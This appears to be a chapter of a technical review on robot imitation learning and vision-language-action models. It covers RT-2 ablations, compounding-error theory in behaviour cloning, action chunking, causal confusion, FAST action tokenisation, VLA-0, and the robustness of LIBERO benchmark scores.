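The robot recordings contain no instruction to move an apple to the number 3, so RT-2's response to that instruction depends on its starting weights and the other data it trained on. The form of the loss can't explain these results, because RT-1 and Gato also learned to predict recorded actions.

Brohan and colleagues tested some of these factors by training several versions of RT-2 based on PaLI-X. The table gives the average success rate under the new conditions.

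| Size | Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5B | Robot data, from random weights | 9 |
| 5B | Robot data, from pretrained weights | 42 |
| 5B | Robot and web data, from pretrained weights | 44 |
| 55B | Robot data, from pretrained weights | 52 |
| 55B | Robot and web data, from pretrained weights | 63 |

The last row is the model that averages 62 in the earlier table, and the paper gives both figures.

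The starting weights made the largest difference. The models in the first two rows have the same architecture, robot data and loss, but success rose from 9% to 42%. Brohan and colleagues did not report how the first model performed on seen tasks. It may have learned those tasks and failed to generalise, or never learned them properly, though its 46% success with easy new backgrounds shows that it learned something.

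Among the pretrained models, more parameters raised scores by 10 points when fine-tuning used only robot data and by 19 when it also used web data. Without pretraining, size did not seem to help, since the 5-billion-parameter model scored 9% and the much smaller RT-1, trained on the same robot data, scored 32%. The two have different architectures, and the larger model used training settings chosen for PaLI-X, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. Even among the pretrained models, size alone did not determine performance, since PaLM-E with 12 billion parameters matched PaLI-X with 55 billion.

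Continuing to train on web data raised the larger model's success rate by 11 points. Brohan and colleagues suggest that this training stops the network from forgetting concepts it learned in pretraining. The smaller model gained only two points, and the effect varied a lot between conditions. Its success rate rose from 24% to 60% with easy new objects but fell from 50% to 29% with hard new backgrounds.

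None of these comparisons included the symbol, reasoning or person tests. RT-2 very likely recognised the number 3 because of its vision-language pretraining, since the robot data could not have taught it. But the paper does not measure how much of that ability came from the starting weights and how much from continued training on web data.

More recent experiments support the view that the starting weights matter. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compared pretrained and from-scratch versions of several vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are vision-language models adapted to output robot actions. On the simulated benchmark Simpler-Bridge, the pretrained versions scored 47 to 55, and those trained from scratch scored 14 to 18. *StarVLA-α* (2026) kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the starting weights. Models that started from random weights did substantially worse on every benchmark,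 and stronger vision-language models generally made better robot policies.

In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning of a pretrained model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA gave a more reliable starting point for learning actions. They conclude that changing the pretrained representation too much can weaken it, which fits Brohan and colleagues' explanation of why web data helps.

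Much of the vision-language pretraining also consisted of predicting text tokens, so next-token prediction did help teach the network what a 3 looks like. But the model trained with the same kind of loss on robot data alone scored 9%, so the objective only had this effect when the data contained the relevant knowledge.

Gato suggests that including web data in the training mixture is not enough either. It was a single network trained on text, captions and robot actions, but the text and image data helped little with most new control tasks. This may be because Gato was much smaller than RT-2, or because text and images made up only 15% of its training mixture. Another possible reason is that the goal in its stacking recordings was always red on blue, so it could learn the task without connecting words with movements. Gato was also never given instructions like those in the symbol tests, so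 we don't know how it would have done. The comparisons within RT-2 are therefore better evidence than the comparison between the two systems.

### New instructions, familiar motions

Brohan and colleagues report that web data widened the range of objects and instructions the robot could handle but did not give it any new motions. The training recordings covered a few skills, such as picking things up, knocking them over and opening drawers. RT-2 did poorly at folding a towel, wiping with a towel, using tools and grasping an object by its handle.

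In a separate tabletop setup, a smaller RT-2 model had to push objects around. When the instruction named an unfamiliar object, the robot moved to the right one but could not always control it, because the model had not learned how the object would move. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana was hard to push because the robot touched it far from its centre of mass.

A variant of RT-2 shows how web knowledge can extend the use of an existing skill. Brohan and colleagues trained it briefly to write a short plan before each action. Given the instruction "I'm hungry", it writes a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, then generates the eight numbers that encode the action. The plan becomes part of the prefix, so the model can generate the movement from a simple instruction like those in its robot data. In another example, it selects a rock as an improvised hammer. The paper gives no success rates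 for these examples.

Brohan and colleagues attribute the lack of new motions to robot data with too little variety in skills. This fits the training objective, since a caption can teach the network to recognise a towel but contains no motor commands to predict for folding one. Next-token training can still produce new motions when new recordings supply them. RoboCat had never trained on removing fruit from a bowl, but it succeeded in 72% of attempts after fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations. It also learned to lift a gear with an unfamiliar arm that had a three-fingered hand, succeeding 86% of the time. After 1,000 demonstrations of inserting wooden shapes into matching holes, however, it succeeded only 13% of the time.

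### What later systems kept

The vision-language-action models in the survey by Kadam and Parsa start from a pretrained vision-language model, as RT-2 did. Many also continue to mix web data with robot data, but the benefit of the web data varies. In tests of π0.5, a 2025 model for cleaning homes that were not in its training data, web data helped mainly with objects that did not appear in the robot data. It had no statistically significant effect on overall task success, whereas data from other robots and environments was important for performance in new homes.

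Most recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) are much smaller than RT-2. In 2024, the open model OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, outperformed a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, and most VLAs from 2025 and 2026 have between 3 and 7 billion. They also tend to predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one action at a time. This has made control much faster. π0 computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds on a single graphics card and can control a robot at up to 50 steps per second.

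Dividing actions into simple bins has become less common, partly because it handles fast, precise movements poorly. Leading systems now usually produce continuous actions using a different training method, flow matching, which can damage the language model's knowledge unless designers take precautions. Some systems still write actions as text, however. VLA-0, from 2025, writes them as ordinary numbers using an unmodified vision-language model, and reportedly outperforms several more complex designs on a simulated benchmark.

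Later models also share Gato's aim of using one network for many bodies and tasks. Qwen-VLA, for example, handles both manipulation and navigation, but like other VLAs it starts from a pretrained vision-language model instead of random weights. RoboCat predicts future images as well as actions, which is still unusual among VLAs. Of the 22 main models that Kadam and Parsa compare, only two predict future observations.

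## Imitation in continuous control: small prediction errors that grow

Gato's prediction loss was a poor guide to how well it acted. More generally, a policy trained by behaviour cloning may predict an expert's recorded actions almost perfectly and still act badly on its own, because its actions affect what it observes next. One slightly wrong movement leaves the robot somewhere the expert never was, and the policy has to predict its next action from there. How much this matters depends largely on the horizon H, the number of steps in the task.

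### Errors that accumulate with length

Yann LeCun, a long-standing critic of large language models, has argued in talks that step-by-step generation must fail on long outputs. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500.

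The formula holds only if the error rate is the same at every step, whatever came before and however long the task is, and no later step can repair an earlier mistake. These are strong assumptions, and neither has to hold for a robot, which can often steer back after a small slip, or for a writer who notices a mistake. The formula would apply to any system that makes its choices one after another, because it doesn't include a training loss.

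A classical result about imitation makes a similar assumption. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that a policy's total loss of reward can grow with the square of the horizon. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. At each step the policy has a probability ε of choosing a different action from the expert, and after its first mistake it is lost and earns nothing more. If each step is worth one unit of reward, the expected loss is

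$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\lesssim\; \min\{H,\ \varepsilon H^2\}$$

The first factors give the probability that the first mistake comes at step t, and the last factor is the reward remaining at that point. With ε = 0.001, the policy loses about 4.9 units of reward over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. If the policy could recover immediately from each mistake, it would lose only 0.1 units over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

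Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that on some tasks no learner can avoid this quadratic growth, even one that can get advice from the expert while it practises. A learner has no information about what the expert would do in states it has never seen, and in these tasks one wrong choice there greatly reduces performance. But they point out a weakness in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight. The example assumes that the policy makes mistakes, but a policy that learned from a single demonstration of the same task would make none.

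### When a longer task costs nothing extra

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the growth in error can disappear when the policy trains on log loss, the loss used in next-token prediction. The older analysis first bounds the average error per step by roughly log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded episodes. It then multiplies this bound by H, the number of steps per episode, and by R, the largest total reward an episode can give.

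Foster and colleagues look at whole episodes instead. Added up over an episode, the log loss is the negative log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions. A policy with a low total is therefore likely to get through the whole episode without departing from the expert. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, this gives

$$\text{expected loss of reward} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,\log\lvert\Pi\rvert}{n}$$

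and the horizon has dropped out. If log|Π|/n is 0.001, R is 1 and the task has 1,000 steps, the older bound allows the policy to lose all its reward, while the new one allows a loss of about 0.001, leaving constants aside. In LeCun's terms, e is not a constant here. Longer episodes contain more recorded steps, and the error per step falls as they get longer.

The result holds only if the candidate policies include the expert's, the total reward stays within a fixed range, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If every step can earn a unit of reward, R equals H and the loss grows linearly. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, there is more to learn in a longer task and the loss grows quadratically again, which is why the result doesn't contradict the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. Quadratic growth can also return when the expert acts partly at random.

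Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the episodes. The gap between the policy and the expert did not grow with episode length in either. Their text generation experiments showed broadly the same result, though less clearly.

### The wrong slope beside the path

These results count a step as correct only if the policy chooses exactly the expert's action. That makes sense for tokens, but a motor command is a continuous number, and a learned policy will almost never output exactly the right one. Performance then depends on how the policy responds to its own small errors, and the recordings may contain very little information about how to respond to them.

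Take a robot that should move along a straight path. Let x be its distance from the path in centimetres and u the sideways correction it makes, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = 0.7\,x_t + u_t$$

Without any correction, 30% of the deviation x disappears at each step. The expert speeds this up by applying the correction u = −0.2x, but a network learns the wrong slope, u = +0.5x. Both rules give zero correction on the path, where x is zero, so they have exactly the same loss if the expert never left the path while recording.

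| Policy | Deviation multiplied each step by | 0.001 cm after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 | practically zero |
| No correction | 0.7 | practically zero |
| Learned | 1.2 | 9.1 cm |

A deviation of a hundredth of a millimetre has grown to 9 cm. At Gato's rate of 20 steps per second, this would take two and a half seconds. The instability comes from the learned policy reacting to its own errors. The robot itself is stable, and a policy that made no corrections would have been safe.

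### Exponential growth in well-behaved systems

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small prediction errors can grow even under conditions that look harmless. The system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away exponentially, with or without the expert in control. The expert's actions are deterministic and change smoothly with the state. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and sees only the expert's demonstrations.

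Their result concerns what they call simple policies. A simple policy looks only at the current state, its average action changes smoothly with that state, and any randomness in its actions is the same everywhere. They construct a family of tasks in which a learner can bring the error on the expert's data down to about ε_n with n demonstrations. Yet for every method that produces a simple policy, there is a task in the family where the error in execution is at least proportional to

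$$\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where L limits how steeply the policy's action changes with the state and M how sharply it bends. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems that behave identically along the expert's path. The corrections that stabilise one make the other unstable, and the demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match what the expert does on the path. Any smooth policy that matches the expert there destabilises one of the systems.

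This argument applies however the policy was trained, whether by behaviour cloning or by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings with rewards attached. Replacing next-action prediction with another objective would therefore not help if the data and the kind of policy stayed the same.

The result doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues, because their analysis requires a policy that matches the expert's actions exactly most of the time. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can reduce its average error on a continuous action to about 1/n and still never match the expert exactly. Dividing the actions into bins makes exact matches possible again but leaves a rounding error that can grow in the same way.

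This theorem covers the worst case, so it shows that some stable systems behave badly, not that most do. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with length. On the system that Simchowitz and colleagues built for the proof, though, the policy's performance got worse as training went on, even as its loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Random movements did better than every policy that had learned from the expert, because the system settled down by itself.

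The problem is worse in unstable systems, where the error can grow as 2^H. No kind of policy avoids this growth if the learner has only the expert's ordinary demonstrations.

### Policies that escape

In stable systems, a policy can escape the bound by giving up one of the properties that make it simple. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system in which each deviation grows by a known factor, but with an unknown sign. With a factor of 1.2,

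$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.2\,x_t + u_t$$

A smooth policy responds to small deviations with roughly u = kx. The deviation is then multiplied by k + 1.2 or k − 1.2, depending on the sign. At least one of these factors has an absolute value of at least 1.2, whatever k is.

A policy that also depends on the time step can alternate between u = −1.2x and u = +1.2x. One of the two is the right correction, so the deviation vanishes within two steps. A policy with memory can do better still by inferring the sign from the result of its last action.

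Randomness can also help if its size depends on the state. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between the same two corrections has an even chance at each step of removing the deviation or multiplying it by 2.4. After ten steps, only about one run in a thousand still has a deviation, but in that run it is more than 6,000 times its original size. Finally, a policy can be deterministic and very jagged, switching between the two corrections in ever narrower bands as x approaches zero.

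These techniques are designed to get around one construction, and nobody would build a robot controller this way. But two popular methods in robotics share some of their features. Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into actions, can vary their randomness from state to state. Policies with action chunks carry out several actions based on an older observation. On the system from the proof, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further.

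### Why action chunks help

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that executing actions in chunks can limit how much errors grow. While a robot carries out a chunk, the policy isn't reacting to new observations, so it can't keep amplifying its own errors. If the system is stable, the deviation shrinks in the meantime. People usually justify action chunks on other grounds, saying that they give a slow network more time to compute or encourage it to plan ahead.

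Suppose the earlier robot with the wrong slope now predicts five actions at a time. It predicts that its first correction will remove the deviation, so the other four actions contain no further correction. The first action is still wrong and multiplies the deviation by 1.2, but the system then multiplies it by 0.7 in each of the next four steps. The factor over the whole chunk is 1.2 × 0.7⁴, or 0.29. After ten chunks, which is again 50 steps, the deviation has shrunk to about four millionths of its original size, even though the policy's slope is still wrong.

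Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. If the system is stable, and the learned policy would be stable in the system its predictions imply, then long enough chunks keep the execution error within a constant multiple of the prediction error, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants, so fairly short chunks are enough. The guarantee requires the robot to execute the whole chunk, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts many actions, executes only the first and then predicts again.

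Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 100 demonstrations of a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs a tool on a frame. They separately varied the length of the action chunks the networks predicted and how many of those actions the arm carried out before the next observation. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the predicted length mattered much less. The networks received the full state and the expert was deterministic, so the improvement can't have come from coping with hidden information or with several different expert strategies. Zhang and colleagues accept that those benefits may add to the effect in other settings.

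Stability was essential for chunking to work. The arm's policy outputs target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them, which makes the combined system stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, has no such controller, and chunking made its performance much worse.

### Recording how the expert recovers

Expert recordings that include small deviations can help where chunks can't, because they let the loss penalise a wrong slope. In the example above, after a push of 0.1 cm off the path, the expert would correct by −0.02 cm and the learned policy would move by +0.05 cm, a difference the loss can measure.

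An established way to get such data is DAgger, a 2011 method that lets the learned policy act and asks the expert what it should have done in the states it reached. This can take many rounds with the expert. Zhang and colleagues show that a simpler procedure can be enough when the expert and the system both respond smoothly and the expert can recover from disturbances:

1. The expert controls the robot, and software adds random noise to each action before the robot carries it out.
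2. The recording keeps the action the expert intended, without the noise.
3. The training data combine these episodes with ordinary ones.

For a given prediction error on the combined data, the execution error then grows at most linearly with the length of the task. Random noise works because it affects the robot through its actions, just as the policy's own mistakes do. The noise therefore pushes the robot in the same directions as those mistakes would, and furthest in the directions where deviations grow fastest.

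After adding noise to an expert's actions, it is easy to train the policy on the wrong ones. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues added noise of about 0.4 to actions that range from −1 to 1. Training on the intended actions improved performance, while training on the noisy ones was disastrous. Episodes without noise are also important, because noise makes the robot drift away from the expert's normal path, where the policy also has to be accurate. The exact proportion of noisy episodes made little difference once there were enough of them.

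On HalfCheetah, this single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger. Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may be a bad idea for robots that do very delicate work. Liu and colleagues similarly used noise to make their orbit predictions more accurate, but they changed only the network's input, whereas this method actually moves the robot and records how the expert responds.

### Copying something that goes with the action

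A policy can also fail because it has learned to rely on the wrong input, even if errors don't build up gradually. Researchers call this causal confusion. One example is a driving network that relied on the dashboard's brake indicator.

Giving a network more information can make this worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulation, where two networks with the same architecture learned from overhead images and one also received the car's recent positions.

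| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far. The collision figures varied a lot, so the distance is better evidence. de Haan and colleagues think the recent positions revealed the driver's previous action, which the network then repeated. That is plausible, but a policy that drives imperfectly also produces a history unlike any in the recordings, which could mislead it even if it had not learned to repeat previous actions.

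*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats repeating the previous action as a distinct and widespread problem. Consecutive actions are often nearly the same, especially when time steps are short, so copying the last one gives a low loss.

Finding out which inputs an expert uses requires breaking their correlation with the other inputs. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, given a list of the ones it could use. They then tried different subsets in the environment and kept those that earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, a few tens of episodes were enough to find the right inputs and recover most of the lost performance. In Pong, the method removed the drop in performance caused by displaying the previous action. It needs inputs that represent the relevant quantities separately, and it did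 worse when the researchers mixed those quantities together. It also needs either rewards or an expert who can answer questions, which recordings alone don't provide.

Robots trained by imitation can still learn to rely on the wrong cues. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and it will then miss the cup when somebody moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of the human demonstrator's gaze to steer the network towards the parts of the image that matter.

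### Treating one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that can affect even a perfect predictor when the expert knew something that the recordings leave out.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model acts by sampling from its predictions, it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert always found one in the recordings, but the actual chance is 50%.

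Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The expert's choice of box is evidence of where the prize is, but the model's own choice is not. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the model observes afterwards. The model's predictions combine the evidence as on the left, and a model that acts should combine it as on the right:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

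The notation do(a) marks an action the model chose itself. Conditioning on a as an ordinary observation differs only by including the factor P(a | θ), which makes the action count as evidence about θ.

This matters most when the model has to learn from experience. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33%, and the model becomes more likely to play machine 3 again after losing.

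In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model settled on the wrong machine twice when it treated its own choices as evidence, and found the best machine all three times when it didn't. These runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities don't depend on the number of runs.

A larger network or more recordings would not remove the error, because the model's predictions about the expert are already correct. Training needs the expert's answers in situations that the model's own actions created. DAgger also collects such answers, but it does so to correct a policy that is inaccurate in unfamiliar states, and it becomes less useful as the policy gets more accurate. Ordinary recordings generally can't replace these answers, because when the model chooses differently from the expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the model's choice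 may come from a situation with a different hidden fact.

The error becomes negligible when the observations reveal what the expert knew, as the demonstrations in Gato's prompts do. RT-2 is given the task in its instruction and doesn't receive its earlier actions as input. Those actions therefore can't be wrongly used as evidence of what the expert knew, but this also prevents RT-2 from using them to learn from a failed attempt.

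## Action tokenisation: the same loss with different encodings

When time steps are short, a model can get a low loss by copying the previous action. Delicate work such as folding clothes can need 50 actions a second, and at that rate, policies that sorted each movement into bins made no progress. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) attributed this failure to the way actions were tokenised rather than to the loss. They kept next-token prediction, changed the tokenisation, and trained a robot to fold laundry.

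### When repeating the last token is nearly right

The usual binning scheme gives each action dimension a separate token at every time step, most often from 256 bins. At 50 steps per second, a policy for a two-armed robot with 14 action dimensions must therefore predict 700 tokens for each one-second action chunk.

A joint that sweeps steadily through all 256 bins in a second moves about 10 bins per step at 25 steps per second, so repeating its last token is always wrong. At 800 steps per second it moves 0.32 bins per step, and repeating the last token is right about 68% of the time. Robots rarely run at 800 steps per second, but repetition can also work at lower rates because joints rarely sweep their whole range in a second. A joint that covers a tenth of its range in a second moves about half a bin per step at 50 steps per second, so repeating the last token is right about half the time.

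A model that has learned only to repeat the previous token behaves much worse than its accuracy suggests. If it gives repetition a probability of 68% and always outputs the most probable token, the joint never moves, because each repeated token becomes part of the input and the model then repeats it.

Pertsch and colleagues explain the problem by noting that the learning signal from a token depends on how much information it adds to the tokens before it. For a smooth movement, this amount approaches zero as the time steps get shorter. The camera image may show exactly where the arm should go, but using the image improves each prediction only slightly, so the network is slow to learn to use it. The star-graph networks had a similar problem, because the recorded path made every node except the first easy to predict.

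The FAST paper tested the idea without a robot, using smooth curves through four random points. A small transformer received the points and had to output the curve as binned tokens. Only the sampling rate changed, from 25 to 800 steps per curve. The predictions were accurate with few steps, but the error rose steeply as the number of steps increased, until the transformer copied its first value and produced a flat line. The curves were no more complex at 800 steps than at 25, so the data can't explain the failure. Encoding the same curves by frequency, as FAST does, kept the error low at every sampling rate.

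### Compressing a movement before predicting it

FAST stands for Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization. It converts a chunk of actions into tokens in five steps:

1. **Normalise.** Software rescales each action dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data land on −1 and 1. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme values from distorting the scale.
2. **Transform.** The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images, rewrites the values of each dimension as a sum of cosine waves. The slow waves capture the overall shape of the movement and the fast ones capture sudden jumps.
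3. **Round.** Software multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds it to a whole number. Most of the fast waves become zero.
4. **Flatten.** The numbers for all dimensions go into one list, with the lowest frequencies first.
5. **Byte-pair encode.** This method, which many language models use for text, merges common combinations into single tokens. Here it turns runs of zeros and other frequent patterns into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024.

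For one dimension with values a_1 to a_H, steps 2 and 3 compute

$$C_k = s_k\sum_{t=1}^{H} a_t\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(t-\tfrac12)}{H}\right), \qquad \bar C_k = \mathrm{round}(10\,C_k)$$

where k runs from 0 to H − 1 and counts how fast the wave oscillates. In the standard version, the constant s_k is √(1/H) for k = 0 and √(2/H) otherwise.

Suppose a joint moves steadily through the eight values −0.7, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Applying an orthonormal discrete cosine transform, multiplying by 10 and rounding gives 0, −13, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Two nonzero numbers describe the movement, and undoing the scaling and the transform recovers every value to within about 0.03. Sampling the same movement more finely would mostly add zeros.

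Pertsch and colleagues compared orderings for step 4 and found that robots moved more stably when the model predicted the low frequencies of all joints first than when it finished one joint before starting the next. With low frequencies first, the model determines the broad movement of the whole arm before it adds detail.

The table shows the average number of tokens for one second of movement. The two methods reproduce the original actions about equally well at these settings.

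| Dataset | Action dimensions | Steps per second | Binning | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

FAST uses roughly 30 tokens per arm for the three datasets with the highest sampling rates, so its token count depends mainly on the movement and hardly on the sampling rate.

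### From no progress to folded shirts

With binned actions, policies made no progress on clearing a table at 20 steps per second or folding shirts at 50. With FAST, the same kind of policy learned both tasks. FAST also greatly improved OpenVLA's performance on the shirt task.

FAST both removes redundancy and makes the sequence much shorter, so its gains could come from either. The curve experiment has the same ambiguity, because going from 25 steps to 800 also lengthens the sequence. An ablation that removes byte-pair encoding from FAST helps to separate the two effects. The model still has to predict hundreds of tokens, but the cosine transform concentrates the information in a few of them. These policies did worse than full FAST but better than binning. Reducing redundancy therefore helps even when the sequence stays long, although the many leftover zeros still hurt performance.

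The cosine transform isn't essential. Pertsch and colleagues also trained a neural network to compress the actions, and its tokens worked far better than bins, though not as well as FAST on the most delicate tasks. They conclude that any sufficiently good compression should speed up training.

FAST also made better use of DROID, a large collection of robot recordings from many locations. Earlier work on DROID had relied on further training for the test setting. Pertsch and colleagues trained a policy on 75,000 successful episodes and then gave the robot written instructions in places it had never seen. They scored the policy over 44 trials with new objects, backgrounds and camera positions, and also tried it informally at three universities, where they did not measure success rates. The policy could pick up objects, open cupboards and turn on taps, but they describe it as far from perfect.

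Finally, they compared the original π0, which generates continuous actions by a method related to diffusion, with a version trained to output FAST tokens instead. The two performed about equally on small datasets, but on the larger table-clearing dataset the FAST version reached high performance in a third of the training steps. It also followed instructions more closely on DROID, where the original often ignored them. After training on about 10,000 hours of robot data, the FAST version matched the original, even at folding laundry, with a fifth of the computing time.

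The FAST version took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 for the diffusion version, because it generated 30 to 60 tokens one after another through the full language model. The delay did not hurt performance on the tasks tested, which all involved stationary robots, but it could matter when a robot has to react quickly.

### Plain numbers in text

Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-0*, took the opposite approach and barely processed the actions. They rescaled each action to a whole number between 0 and 1,000 and trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to write the numbers as text, separated by spaces. They did not change the model's vocabulary or architecture, and the loss was ordinary cross-entropy on the text.

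The VLA-0 paper tests its model on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out instructions such as putting orange juice in a basket. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks. One varies the layout, one the objects and one the goal, and the fourth contains longer tasks. VLA-0 succeeded in 94.7% of trials, the highest score among the compared models without large-scale pretraining on robot data. The next best reached 93.3%, and a version of π0-FAST reached 71.8%. VLA-0 also beat several models with such pretraining, but not OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, which scored 97.1%.

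Training the model to write numbers was only part of the recipe. Goyal and colleagues removed or changed one element at a time:

| Version | Success on LIBERO (%) |
|---|---|
| Full VLA-0 | 94.7 |
| Without averaging overlapping predictions | 92.0 |
| Without masking action text | 93.5 |
| Scale of 0 to 250 | 93.2 |
| Scale of 0 to 4,000 | 94.2 |

Each chunk covers several future steps, so by the time the robot reaches a step, there are several predictions of that action to average. Masking discourages copying by hiding random characters of the recorded action during training, which forces the model to rely on the image and the instruction instead of auto-completing the numbers. This is a milder form of the teacherless training that let GPT-2 large solve the star graph. But masking added only 1.2 points, so copying can't have been a severe problem for VLA-0 on this benchmark.

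A low control frequency doesn't fully explain why. *ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIBERO's actions come at 20 steps per second, and binning failed at that rate when Pertsch and colleagues trained a robot to clear a table. Shorter chunks may have helped. Goyal and colleagues say averaging predictions on their real robot would take eight copies of the model, which suggests each chunk has eight actions. At 20 steps per second, that is 0.4 seconds of movement, or 56 numbers, compared with 140 in a one-second chunk. The finer scale also makes exact repetition rarer. A joint that covers a tenth of its range in a second moves 1.3 levels per step on a scale of 256 and 5 levels on a scale of 1,000.

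LIBERO may also be easier than clearing a real table. *FASTer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists a policy with simple binning that scored 54.1% on it, which is poor but far from no progress. In real-robot tests of pushing, turning and picking up objects, VLA-0 beat a competing model by 12.5 points while running at only 4 steps per second. These results don't show whether plain numbers would work for folding shirts at 50 steps per second.

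### What a LIBERO score shows

Many models now score above 90% on LIBERO, and two benchmarks from 2025 examine what these scores mean by changing the scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores this high "largely reflect rote memorization" of fixed responses from the training data. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the LIBERO-PRO protocol as changing the objects, their positions, the instruction or the task itself, and measuring success separately for each kind of change.

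*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) has about 10,000 test variants, covering seven kinds of change. Some move the camera or start the arm in a different pose, and others reword the instruction, for example from "pick up" to "grasp". The table compares OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT with a more recent model that *RoboSeed* (2026) tested without extra training on the changed scenes. The standard scores for the first two come from the comparison by Goyal and colleagues.

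| Test | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | Model in *RoboSeed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 76.5 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| Camera moved | 0.8 | 56.4 | 65.7 |
| Different starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 60.8 |
| Instruction reworded | 23.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| Lighting changed | 8.1 | 88.7 | 94.9 |
| Background changed | 34.8 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| All LIBERO-Plus variants | 15.6 | 69.6 | 80.0 |

The two better models mostly succeed under new lighting and against new backgrounds, so "rote memorisation" is too strong a term for what they do. But OpenVLA-OFT fails in about two thirds of the trials that start from a different pose, as one would expect of a policy that learned the right movements only near the recorded ones. The scores for reworded instructions are harder to interpret, because a policy that ignored the instruction and recognised the task from the scene would also be unaffected by new wording.

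The weaknesses also differ between models. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds 96.2% of the time from changed starting poses but only 60.9% of the time when the camera moves. A single LIBERO score does not show such differences, and it is also a poor guide to which tokeniser is better, because so many models score close to the maximum.

### Comparing tokenisers on the same model

The tokeniser in *FASTer* uses a neural network to compress a chunk of actions into a set of vectors, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A second codebook encodes the remaining error, and a third encodes the error left after that. On LIBERO this always gives 21 tokens per chunk, whereas the number of FAST tokens varies.

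Liu and colleagues trained five vision-language models on LIBERO, once with the FAST tokeniser and once with their own. All five did better with the new tokeniser, by 1.3 to 17.3 percentage points. InternVL3.5-2B was the weakest model with FAST, at 79.4%, and the strongest with the new tokeniser, at 96.7%. Comparing the models with only one tokeniser could therefore mislead researchers about which suits robot control best.

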